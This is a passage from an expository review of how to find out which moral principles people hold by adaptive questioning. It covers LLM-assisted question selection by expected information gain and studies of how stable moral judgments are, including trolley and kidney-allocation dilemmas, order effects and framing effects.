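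Thirty people judged 720 of these images along with 100 ordinary digits. The program that best predicted their judgements recognises a digit by modelling what images of each digit look like, but no program fully explained what people saw.

### Choosing among the drafts

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found in *BED-LLM* that having a language model write the questions and make the predictions, and doing the rest of the calculation outside it, works better than simply asking the model for the most informative question. They tested this on Twenty Questions, a game in which a player tries to identify a person or thing by asking yes-or-no questions.

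On each turn, the model lists possible answers and discards any that conflict with earlier replies. It then drafts several questions. For each question, the program takes the model's probability of a "yes" under each possible answer and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected information gain. The program asks the question with the highest gain and adds the reply to the record.

The researchers illustrate the calculation with a famous man born in the 20th century, who might be Barack Obama, Elvis Presley or Banksy, among others. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an uncertainty of 0.97, which would fall to 0.17 if the person's identity were known, so the gain is 0.80. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is almost as uncertain, at 0.89, but knowing that the person is Elvis would hardly help to predict it, so the gain is only 0.01. A moral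 case that leaves out an essential fact has the same defect, since its verdict is hard to predict mostly because of the missing fact.

The table shows how often GPT-4o found the answer within 20 questions. Each column covers 100 games.

| How the program chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model simply asked a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model picked from a list of drafts | 70% | 50% | 42% |
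| Most even split of the possible answers | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Least predictable reply | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Expected information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Expected information gain, without discarding answers that conflict with earlier replies | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The last row shows that the model was bad at keeping track of earlier replies. It often suggested answers that those replies had ruled out, and it became confident too early. For moral principles, the program rather than the model should therefore store the verdicts and update the probabilities.

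The program discards any possible answer that makes an earlier reply too unlikely. This would need changing because people make slips, and it would be better to lower a principle's probability, as Nowak's method does. The program doesn't depend on a fixed list of possibilities, though, because the model keeps suggesting new ones that fit the replies so far. If a person's verdicts ruled out both promise principles, the model could propose another, as Thomson did whenever a case refuted one of hers.

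A second test was closer to moral preferences. The program asked five multiple-choice questions about someone's taste in films, then recommended ten films. Choosing questions by information gain led to somewhat better recommendations than leaving the choice of questions to the model. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer brought no improvement. But in both this test and Twenty Questions, language models answered in place of people, and they might not be good substitutes in moral research. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, found that GPT-4 could imitate people's answers well about which articles they would like to read or which email addresses a website should accept, but not about a moral question.

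### Cases that people can't judge

People couldn't read many of the controversial digits, just as they couldn't read many of the invented images in the handwriting experiment that Baum and Lang reported in 1992. When Golan and colleagues set two ordinary recognition programs against each other, the resulting images often looked like noise to people, although both programs classified them as digits with high confidence. Such an image is evidence against both programs, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

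Language models rarely write nonsense, so an unusable moral case is harder to spot. It may read smoothly but leave out a relevant fact, such as whether a character knew it would rain. It may also contradict itself or depend on something impossible that the reader won't really accept.

One way to prevent this is to limit what the generator can produce. In their later study of faces, Golan and colleagues used a program that draws faces from a set of measurements, instead of changing pixels directly. They kept every measurement within two standard deviations of the average, so all the images were plausible faces, and the search could still find ones that separated the six networks. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second set of faces and got the same winner. A program could limit moral cases similarly, for instance by having the model change one or two details of an event from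 a news report or a court record.

Such limits can favour one hypothesis. The winning network in the face study had been trained to work out the measurements behind faces drawn by that same program. Golan and colleagues point out that this gave it favourable conditions, and they plan to try other ways of generating faces. Likewise, a model that leans towards the harm principle might write cases with vivid injuries and only a passing mention of who released whom. Using several models to write the cases, or having them describe each case in two ways, would show whether the result depends on the model doing the writing.

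Another filter is to require a reason for every predicted verdict. When Dong and colleagues built their sets of four cases, they had to explain in a sentence or two why each group would reach its verdict. If an explanation seemed forced, they had to change the case, the policy or the description of the group. They also required cases to resemble real programmes and disputes, and ruled out technical loopholes. These checks would probably catch the case of the atom-for-atom tomatoes.

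Expected information gain also filters out unclear questions, since they score low, but only if the model can predict when people would be unsure. The digit programs assigned high confidence to images in which people saw nothing. The surest check is to show each shortlisted case to a few people, ask them to retell what happened, and drop the case if their accounts differ on anything that matters to the principles. In the main study, people should be able to answer that they can't tell, because a forced guess would look like a verdict and could eliminate a principle.

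A strict filter can remove the cases that separate two principles. If it removed every patient whose age and remaining years don't match the usual pattern, no case would be left to separate "most life-years" from "youngest first", so a questioner may have to accept some strange cases.

### What has been tried with people

None of these studies tested the whole procedure on moral principles with human judges. The experiments with digits and faces had human judges, rival hypotheses and inputs built to separate those hypotheses, but the judgments were not moral ones. The fairness study described earlier had rival moral principles and human judges, but its cases were sets of numbers, and no language model wrote them or interpreted the principles.

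Li and colleagues came closest to testing model-written moral cases. They studied when, if ever, people think it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 questioned participants for up to five minutes, adapting its questions to their earlier answers. It gave some participants edge cases, such as stealing from a large company that wouldn't notice the loss, in order to feed a family that couldn't afford food. It asked others yes-or-no or open-ended questions. A separate group wrote a short paragraph about their views instead. Between 20 and 30 people tried each method. Everyone then judged new bread scenarios that the researchers had written, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from their earlier answers or paragraphs.

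All three kinds of questioning significantly improved the predictions over having no information about the person. Yes-or-no questions also did somewhat better than the written paragraphs, but with so few people this could have been chance. On average, participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph. The questioning didn't seem to change people's moral views, since those who answered questions judged the new scenarios much like those who wrote paragraphs.

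One advantage of asking in words is that participants can explain what their verdict depends on. One participant wrote that stealing to feed the family would probably be fine, but that stealing to get back at the company would be a problem. A bare "yes" would not have revealed that the motive mattered. A questioner could use such a remark to add a principle to the list or to write the next case.

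The study didn't compare any principles, though. It told GPT-4 only to ask something informative and easy to answer, and didn't measure whether the resulting edge cases separated one moral view from another. The bread experiment also had no group that answered randomly chosen cases, because the researchers had no existing collection to draw from. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 chose its cases well or whether any five minutes of questions about bread would have worked equally well. Li and colleagues suggest scoring disagreement explicitly as a next step. A test of the full procedure would give some people the highest-scoring cases and others a random selection of the same model's drafts, then compare how well the top-ranked principles predicted each person's verdicts on new cases.

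## Do people give the same answer when the case is repeated?

The calculations so far have assumed an error rate. Researchers can estimate it by giving people the same case again days or weeks later. *Test-retest stability* is how often a person's answers match. Some studies report it as a correlation, some as the share of people who reversed their answer, and some as the share of answers that differ from the person's usual answer. These figures are easy to confuse, and a correlation can't be turned into an error rate.

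### The same dilemmas a week later

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, surveyed 122 adults twice, at least eight days apart. Participants read five sacrificial dilemmas, which are cases like the trolley problem where someone can prevent a large loss only by causing a smaller one, and answered yes or no to whether each sacrifice was appropriate. Participants' average answers in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

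Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, put six dilemmas to 288 people, nearly all of them British. In each, causing one death would save five others. Participants rated whether the character should do it, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not), with 4 labelled "Neither". They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the repetition less obvious. A reversal is a move from one side of the midpoint to the other. The last column of the table uses a conversion explained below.

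| Dilemma | What the character would do | Correlation | Reversed | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Divert poison gas from five workers to one | 0.55 | 20% | 11% |
| Shark | Lure a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 0.62 | 16% | 9% |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so the rest can escape | 0.66 | 16% | 9% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so soldiers don't find the group | 0.74 | 12% | 6% |
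| Footbridge | Push a large man in front of a railway car | 0.72 | 10% | 5% |
| Transplant | Kill a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 8% | 4% |

The correlations again averaged 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say this replicates the earlier result. But Helzer and colleagues correlated averages of five answers, in which random errors partly cancel out, while the new figure comes from single answers. Single answers in the earlier study were therefore probably less stable than those in the new one.

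A correlation is a poor guide to the error rate. The transplant dilemma had the fewest reversals but one of the lowest correlations, probably because most people firmly reject killing the patient. When nearly everyone gives a similar rating, a few changes can weaken the correlation.

The average reversal covered 3.6 points of the seven-point scale, so the reversals weren't just small shifts around the midpoint. They were also spread across many participants, not confined to a careless few. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never reversed, 33% reversed once and 21% more than once. If everyone had been equally likely to reverse on a given dilemma, about 41% would never have reversed, which is close to the actual 46%.

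### Did people have reasons for changing?

Someone who thinks a dilemma over and changes their mind hasn't made an error, and a questioner should use the later answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore invited everyone back for a third round, again after six to eight days, and analysed the answers of the 241 people who completed it properly.

A considered change of mind should last. If all the reversals had been lasting changes, people who reversed between the first two rounds would have been no more likely than others to reverse again. If they had all been random slips at a single rate, half of the people who reversed once would have reversed again, because half the time the slip would have been in the second round and the third answer would have gone back to the first. Only about 8% of the others would have reversed, so the odds of a reversal would have been about eleven times as high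 for people who had already reversed. The odds were actually about five times as high in the published analysis and nearly eight times as high in an earlier analysis of the same data, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020). Both analyses adjusted for differences between people and dilemmas, so the comparison is rough, but it points to a lot of random error with perhaps some lasting change.

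When the researchers also asked people directly, only 16% said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with someone. These people accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds, so they reversed hardly more often than everyone else. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking weren't more likely to reverse either. People don't always know why they changed an answer, and the open-mindedness test is a crude measure, but none of the three checks suggests that most reversals were made for a reason.

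### Turning reversals into an error rate

Suppose someone has a settled view of a case but answers against it with probability e, independently each time. Their two answers differ if the first is wrong and the second right, or the other way round, so

P(answers differ) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

If d is the share of people who reversed, solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

For the gas dilemma, d is 0.20, which gives an error rate e of 0.11. Across all six dilemmas, d averages 0.14, which gives an e of about 0.08.

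The conversion assumes that nobody's view changed in between, that everyone has the same error rate, and that the two errors are unrelated. Real changes of mind make the estimate too high. It is too low if memory or misleading wording makes people give the same wrong answer twice. (How much the wording matters is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

Differences between people can also make the estimate too low. Suppose half of the participants never err and the other half answer at random. The average error rate is then 25%. A quarter of all participants will reverse their answers, so the formula gives an error rate of only 15%.

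The midpoint of the scale also affects the reversal rate. In the gas dilemma, another 15% of participants moved to or from the midpoint, "Neither", and these moves don't count as reversals. A kidney case has no such option. If half of that 15% would have reversed when forced to choose, the total reversal rate would have been 27.5% and the error rate about 16%.

### Kidney choices over ten sessions

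When each person answers the same case more than twice, researchers can see which answer the person usually gives and count the exceptions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to choose between two kidney patients in a series of pairs, in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of these appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The researchers ran the study twice, analysing 19 people in the first version and 52 in the second, which showed each of the six pairs twice per session.

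They measure stability as the share of answers that match the person's more frequent answer to that pair. The remaining share already estimates the error rate e, so it doesn't need the conversion.

In the second version, nearly everyone chose the same patient in three of the six pairs, and people gave their usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. For the three pairs that divided participants, people gave their usual answer 86%, 86% and 88% of the time, an error rate of 12 to 14%.

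The most evenly divided pair best shows how much of the disagreement came from unstable answers. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has waited five years and has one elderly dependant. Patient B would gain 20 years, has waited three and has no dependants. They also differ in weight and in how much they could work. Patient A received 53% of all answers and Patient B 47%. If everyone had tossed a coin, the split would have been about the same, but people would have given their own more frequent answer only about 59% of the time. They actually gave it 86% of the time, so most of the disagreement was between people who each had a fairly steady view.

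Clicking the wrong patient doesn't explain much of the instability. Participants could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste isn't a good explanation either, because on the pair just described, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. The number of features they had to compare is also a poor explanation, because people were 99% stable on one of the lopsided pairs that differed on all five features, as did the three divided pairs.

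Participants' answers tended to be less stable when the choice was close for them. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, added up the weights for each patient, and took the difference between the two patients' scores. On the three divided pairs, this difference had a correlation of 0.43 with stability.

However, the estimated scores are only a rough guide to where someone is undecided. The researchers fitted a line relating stability to the difference in scores, and it predicts 86% stability even when the scores are equal. If people were undecided in those cases, their stability would be close to the coin-tosser's 59%. Either the estimated weights are imprecise, or some people weren't adding up weighted features.

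### A larger study with harder trade-offs

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with far more people, planned as five sessions about two days apart. The results cover only the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. These 404 may well be more careful than those who dropped out, so answers could be less stable in an ordinary survey.

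Each session again had 60 pairs of patients. The patients now had eight features: dependants, life-years gained, years waited, weekly working hours after the transplant, drinking, violent crimes, weight, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs came up twice in every session, so each person judged each of them between six and ten times. The researchers generated nearly all the other pairs at random.

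The repeated pairs had three levels of difficulty. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the next two, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. For example, patient A is obese and has no children, while patient B is of normal weight and has three children. But B has a drink a day and two convictions for violent crime, and A has neither. In the two hardest pairs, four features favoured each patient.

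On average, people went against their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were most stable for the two easiest pairs. The chance that someone's answer changes from one occasion to the next is higher than these rates. If a person goes against their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same pair will differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

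The figures also understate how undecided some people were. Someone who guesses six times will usually pick one patient more often than the other by chance, so on average only 34% of their guesses will count as exceptions, instead of 50%.

To be 95% confident which of two equally likely principles a person holds, a questioner needs an average of about 2.3 separating cases if the error rate is 6%, and about 4.8 if it is 20%.

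Keswani and colleagues also used each person's answers to the other pairs to estimate how close a given pair was for that person. Answers were less stable for closer pairs. In their model, when the two patients' scores differ by 2, the person has an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scoring one. Stability was about nine percentage points lower when the scores were equal than when they differed by 2. It was also lower among people who used many features and among those who took longer to answer.

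### Did the person change, or only the answers?

A person's answers can be unstable because they apply the same priorities unreliably or because their priorities change. To tell these apart, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. They then measured how well each person's models agreed in their predictions on 10,000 random pairs, correcting for chance agreement. They split participants at the median on this agreement and at the median on the stability of their answers to the repeated pairs.

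| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Similar | 147 | Used few features, then relied even more on the main one |
| Stable | Different | 49 | Started with more features, then relied more on the main one |
| Unstable | Similar | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Different | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

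"Unstable" here means only that a person was in the less stable half, so the table doesn't show that half of all people are unstable in an absolute sense. Most people were either stable on both measures or unstable on both. Some of this overlap would occur even if people's priorities never changed, because a model fitted to 60 unreliable answers will vary from session to session.

Boerstler and colleagues checked how large this effect can be. They simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, and fitted a model to each simulated person's answers in each session. In the study with 52 people, models of the same simulated person from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. For real participants, models of the same person agreed on 80%, and models of different people on 73%. So people's models differed between sessions more than the fitting alone would explain, and only a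 little less than they differed from other people's.

The instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's pooled answers had a gap of only five points, but it did worse on every group. A gap is to be expected, because if someone answers against their own view 20% of the time, even a program that always predicts their view will be wrong about 20% of their answers.

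But random errors can't explain all of the instability, because they would make predictions equally bad whether the next answer came an hour or a week later. For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, predictions got worse as more questions passed since the training session, and this decline was clear for three of the four training sessions. Across all participants, models trained on sessions further apart also agreed slightly less. Some people's priorities seem to have drifted within two weeks, which violates one of the assumptions behind the error-rate formula.

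Stability isn't always a good sign, either. The people with the most stable answers tended to use fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues can't tell which from the choices alone. When participants scored how much each feature had influenced them, the stable groups' scores matched their choices less well than the unstable groups' scores did, although this difference was only just statistically significant.

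### Are dilemmas less stable than other moral questions?

Rehren did not find that answers to sacrificial dilemmas were unusually unstable. He had expected them to be, because these dilemmas set two strong moral considerations against each other. He compared the dilemmas with statements from two questionnaires about moral values, such as whether it is acceptable to steal food when starving. On the dilemmas, 14% of ratings reversed between the first two rounds and 12% between the next two. On one of the questionnaires, the figures were 13–20% and 10–15%, depending on the moral value.

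The similar figures don't establish much about whether people answer the dilemmas or the questionnaire more consistently. The dilemma rounds were a week apart, while the questionnaire rounds were about two and a half years apart and then one year apart. People had far more time to change their views between the questionnaire rounds, so answers to the dilemmas could actually be less stable. But another sample, which answered the same questionnaire again after only 30 days, had correlations of 0.46 to 0.75, mostly lower than those in the sample with the long gaps. Differences between samples seem to matter at least as much as the time between rounds, and nobody in these comparisons answered both kinds of question.

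Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, combined five studies covering 19 topics and found that people's attitudes changed less over time when they saw the issue as a moral one. These were general attitudes, though, and someone can be convinced that waiting time matters but still waver over how many life-years should outweigh it.

### Consistent answers to different cases

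A person's answers to different cases can also be consistent with each other, which is different from giving the same answer when a case is repeated. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war. Bombing civilians would bring a quicker surrender and save a larger number of soldiers. Each person judged 21 versions with different numbers of lives at stake, and most versions allowed compromises, such as sacrificing some civilians to save some of the soldiers.

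The researchers checked whether each person's 21 answers could all come from one fixed way of weighing civilians' lives against soldiers' lives. Two answers contradict each other if one implies that outcome X is better than outcome Y and the other implies the reverse. In the basic scenario, in which neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war, 71% of people never contradicted themselves. Random answers typically produced 61 contradictions. The researchers also simulated people who were consistent except for one random answer, and only 39% of these had no contradictions.

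This is good evidence that many people weigh the two kinds of lives consistently while they answer a series of questions, but weak evidence about whether they would give the same answer if a case were repeated. The researchers gave each version twice, but the second time they changed whether the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Someone could also answer consistently within each session but weigh the lives differently a week later.

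The compromise options may also have helped people stay consistent. Someone whose priorities shift slightly can go from sacrificing two million civilians to sacrificing three million without necessarily contradicting their other answers. With only two options, the same shift either changes nothing or reverses the verdict.

### A separating case can be easy to answer

People often give the same answer when a case chosen to separate principles is repeated. Close calls produce unstable answers, but a case can divide the principles evenly without being a close call for anyone who follows one of them.

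In case 2 of the kidney example, patient A would gain 20 years of life and has waited two years, while patient B would gain 10 and has waited six. The case splits the four original principles two against two. Someone who goes only by waiting time will easily choose B, who has waited three times as long, and someone who goes only by life-years will easily choose A. But a person who counts each year of waiting as 2.5 life-years gives both patients a score of 25 (20 + 5 for A and 10 + 15 for B). That person has no reason to prefer either patient, so their answer may well change from day to day.

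The six sacrificial dilemmas are consistent with this. All six separate "save the greater number" from "never kill an innocent person", but reversal rates ranged from 8% for the transplant case to 20% for the gas case. If separating these principles were enough to make people change their answers, the two cases should have had similar reversal rates.

When two principles are very similar, any case that separates them has to be a fairly close call. Suppose one person counts a year of waiting as two life-years and another counts it as three. Patient B has waited T years longer than patient A, and A would gain L more life-years than B. The two people disagree only if L is between 2T and 3T. The clearest such case has L = 2.5T, which puts each person's preferred patient ahead by T/2 life-years, or two life-years if B has waited four years longer. The questioner can widen the margin by making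 T larger, but only until the waiting times become unrealistic. To separate "most life-years" from "longest wait", by contrast, the questioner can make both differences as large as is plausible, and neither person has to think hard.

### Which selection rules ask about close calls?

Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to difficult cases are the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other. If so, a questioner who wants to learn someone's exact trade-off needs the answers that are least stable. In the earlier bisection example, the person would trade 5.5 life-years for a year of waiting, and the questions gave A an extra 8, 4, 6 and then 5 life-years. The first is 2.5 life-years away from the person's tie, and the last two are only 0.5 away. The person will probably make more errors as the search goes on, so the later answers will narrow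 the range less reliably than the first ones.

A questioner who only wants to know which principle someone follows doesn't need cases so close to a tie, but some selection rules will pick them anyway.

| Selection rule | What it favours | Risk of unstable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling, or picking the case closest to a tie | The least predictable answer | High |
| Bisection | The middle of the remaining range | Grows as the range shrinks |
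| Halving, vote entropy and exact EC² | Principles on opposite sides, however narrowly | Depends on the candidate set |
| Expected information gain with one fixed error rate | Principles on opposite sides, however narrowly | Depends on the candidate set |
| Expected information gain with more errors near a tie | Principles that firmly disagree | Lower |
| The score for controversial images | Two hypotheses that are both confident and contradict each other | Lower |

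Rules that choose cases only by counting how many principles favor each answer will often pick clear cases by luck if the list of principles is short and the principles are very different. But if the candidates are hundreds of slightly different weightings, a case that evenly splits those that remain tends to be one where the person is almost undecided.

Using a realistic error rate for each case can change which case looks best. Suppose one case splits four equally likely principles two against two, but is so hard that 20% of answers are errors. It provides 0.28 bits of information. An easier case that splits the principles three against one, with a 6% error rate, provides 0.53 bits. Choosing by the split alone, or assuming the same error rate for both, would favor the first case and yield about half as much information. The formula in the fairness study already allows a different error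 rate for each case, but the study assumed those rates instead of estimating them from repeated questions.

The lower risk in the last two rows also depends on the person following one of the listed principles. A program given only "most life-years" and "longest wait" will rate case 2 as clear under both, even though the case is a tie for someone who combines them.

Keswani and colleagues chose their cases by the number of trade-offs and by how much people in a pilot survey agreed, Boerstler and colleagues looked for pairs that would or wouldn't divide participants, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used standard dilemmas from earlier research. None of the repeated-question studies described here used cases chosen because particular principles give different verdicts on them. So the studies can show that answers to close calls are unstable, but not how stable answers are on the cases an adaptive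 program would pick.

A direct test would need clear and close versions of both separating and non-separating cases. If answers change because a case is close, rather than because it separates the principles, people should be about as stable on clear separating cases as on clear cases where all the principles agree.

Repeating a case can also provide evidence about which principle someone uses. Suppose someone answers case 2 once with A and once with B. If they go only by waiting time and make errors 2% of the time on such a clear case, the chance of two different answers is about 4%. If they combine the two features and the case is a tie for them, the chance is 50%. The change of answer is therefore about thirteen times as likely under the combined principle. A program that treats every change as a slip would discard this evidence.

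## Do the order and wording of the cases change the answers?

A person's answer to a case can depend on what they were asked just before. Thomson introduced her loop case after the switch case and judged that turning the trolley was still permissible, which counted against the principle that one may not use a person. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton 2014) lists an experiment by Liao and colleagues that varied what people read before the loop case. Of those who started with the switch case, 34% disagreed that turning the trolley was permissible, compared with 56% of those who started with the footbridge case. The loop case would therefore have counted against the principle for most people in the first group and in its favour for most people in the second.

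### Why adaptive questioning is more exposed

In an ordinary survey, researchers can give everyone the same cases in shuffled order. Order effects then differ from person to person and partly cancel out in the average. Adaptive questioning loses much of this protection, because an early answer affects both which case comes next and how the person answers it. The aim is also usually to find one person's principle, and errors that cancel out over a hundred people can still give the wrong result for many of them.

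Suppose the three candidate principles are "save the greater number", which permits both flipping the switch and pushing the man off the footbridge, "never kill", which forbids both, and double effect, which permits only the switch. Some people reject the footbridge in either order, but accept the switch if they meet it first and reject it straight after the footbridge. A program that starts with the switch will record a yes and a no from such a person and infer double effect, while one that starts with the footbridge will record two noes and infer "never kill". Each pair of answers fits one of the principles, so neither record looks mistaken.

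If the program always opens with its highest-scoring case, everyone starts with the same case, so the researchers can't detect its effect on later answers. Srivastava and colleagues avoided this in the fairness study by drawing the first question at random.

Order effects also make a program's confidence too high. If two principles start out equally likely and the error rate is 15%, two answers that favor the same principle should give 97% confidence in it. But suppose that half the time, a person chooses the second answer to be consistent with the first, and otherwise judges the new case afresh. Two matching answers then justify only 90% confidence.

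### Are philosophers immune?

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of dilemmas in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' answers about as much as it changed everyone else's.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether these philosophers answered as they did because they weren't specialists or hadn't thought hard enough. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch, a version of the switch case, and either Push, a version of the footbridge case, or Drop, in which a lever drops the person into the trolley's path instead. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally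 bad), with 4 as neutral. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Case | Average if rated first | Average if rated second | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Each case's rating moved towards the other's, and Switch moved the most, from slightly good to slightly bad. As a result, 24% of people gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. A principle that treats the two cases alike would have gained more than 20 percentage points of support from the order alone.

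The order of the cases had no less effect on philosophers who said they were familiar with the trolley problem, had expertise in it, or already had a stable opinion about it. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two cases the same was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%, though the larger rise among the ethics professors could be due to chance.

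Half of the participants were also told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect was no smaller, so telling people to think carefully does little to reduce it.

### Does the order change the principle too?

At the end of the 2012 experiment, participants said whether killing one person as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect. Double effect implies that it is worse. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers gave that answer if they had seen Switch before Push, but only 46% if they had seen Push first. Also reordering a second pair of cases, about moral luck, widened the gap to 70% against 28%. Even among people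 with a philosophy PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. All the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they answered, so neither group had information that the other lacked.

This result did not replicate in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. But the new experiment differed from the original in several ways, and the condition most like the original included only 66 philosophers who hadn't heard of such research, too few for a proper comparison. It is well supported that order affects verdicts, but still uncertain whether it affects which general principles people endorse.

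The choice of cases may matter as well as their order. Double effect treats Push and Drop alike, because in both the person's death is the means of saving the five. Yet 60% of non-philosophers endorsed double effect after reading Push and Switch, compared with 50% after reading Drop and Switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that the physical shove makes Push and Switch seem more different, and that people then endorse double effect to explain the difference. If so, a vivid detail in a case meant to separate principles can increase support for a principle unrelated to that detail. Among philosophers the gap was smaller, 63% to 57%, and could be due to chance.

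### Which cases influence which?

Order changes people's answers to some cases much more than others. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, proposed that order affects judgments only of actions that people normally accept, and only when the case just before involves an action they reject. When their cases ran from the most acceptable action to the least, 32% of participants said that a character shouldn't turn the trolley in the switch case. In the reverse order, 68% did. Answers to the footbridge case hardly changed, with 76% and 80% against pushing. Each group had only 25 people, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

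*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such experiments, describes the pattern as a ratchet, with later judgements becoming stricter but not laxer. It finds signs of publication bias but concludes that order effects are probably real. The pattern doesn't always hold, since in the larger 2015 experiment Push and Drop both got slightly milder ratings when they were shown second.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, attribute the asymmetry to how people picture causes and effects. Flipping the switch has two separate results, saving five people and killing one. The footbridge case draws attention to the path from the action to a death, and people who then read the switch case find a similar path there. The effect is weaker in the other direction because pushing the man saves the five only through his death, so people can't focus on the rescue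 without also considering the killing. The theory also requires that people normally evaluate the two cases differently. Wiegmann and Waldmann tested its predictions in five experiments with dilemmas from several domains, and used a sixth to examine how people represent the action.

This complicates the choice of separating cases. To test double effect, a questioner wants two cases with much the same structure, one that people usually accept and one that they usually reject. Such pairs are the ones in which the first answer is most likely to influence the second.

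### When a counterexample changes the principle

So far, the person's principle has stayed the same while the program tried to discover it. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) found in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* that a single case can change a principle people say they hold. Participants judged six short stories, the last of which was the transplant case for one group and an ordinary story with no moral question for the other. Everyone then rated on an unmarked slider how far they agreed that one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives".

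People who had just read the transplant case agreed less (d = 0.79), and they still agreed less about six hours later, without seeing the case again (d = 0.59). These figures come from the 67 of 195 people who returned for the second part. The dropouts' first ratings didn't differ significantly from theirs.

A second experiment, with 117 people in the final analysis, gave the same result. In a random pair of one person who had read the transplant case and one who had not, the one who had not would agree more with the principle 82% of the time straight afterwards and 80% of the time after the delay. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. For participants who rated the principle only after the delay, it was 67%, so they seem to have revised their view without anyone asking about it.

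Another explanation is that the transplant case made the principle clearer to participants. Someone might agree with "whatever means necessary" without thinking of murder until the case brings it to mind. Horne and colleagues accept that some participants may have read the principle in this weaker way, though they think most would have had killing in mind.

A program that treats all verdicts as evidence about one fixed rule would give misleading results if a person's principle really changed partway through. Suppose a person gives five verdicts that favour saving the greater number, considers the transplant case, and then gives five that favour never killing. If the program assumes a constant error rate, the two sets of verdicts cancel out and it assigns the two principles even odds, as it might for someone who guessed. Fitting the early and late verdicts separately would show that the person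 was consistent within each half.

### Wording and ways of asking

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment also included a classic test of wording. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Some participants instead read the same options described by how many people would die. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers preferred the gamble if the first scenario they read described deaths, and 32% if it described lives saved. Among participants who weren't philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%.

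Even the choice between "you" and a name can change the answers. Demaree-Cotton's table includes a study in which someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% said that "you" would be obliged to shoot, but 53% said that "Jim" would be. The difference was reversed among philosophers, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is merely a difference in wording, because people know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

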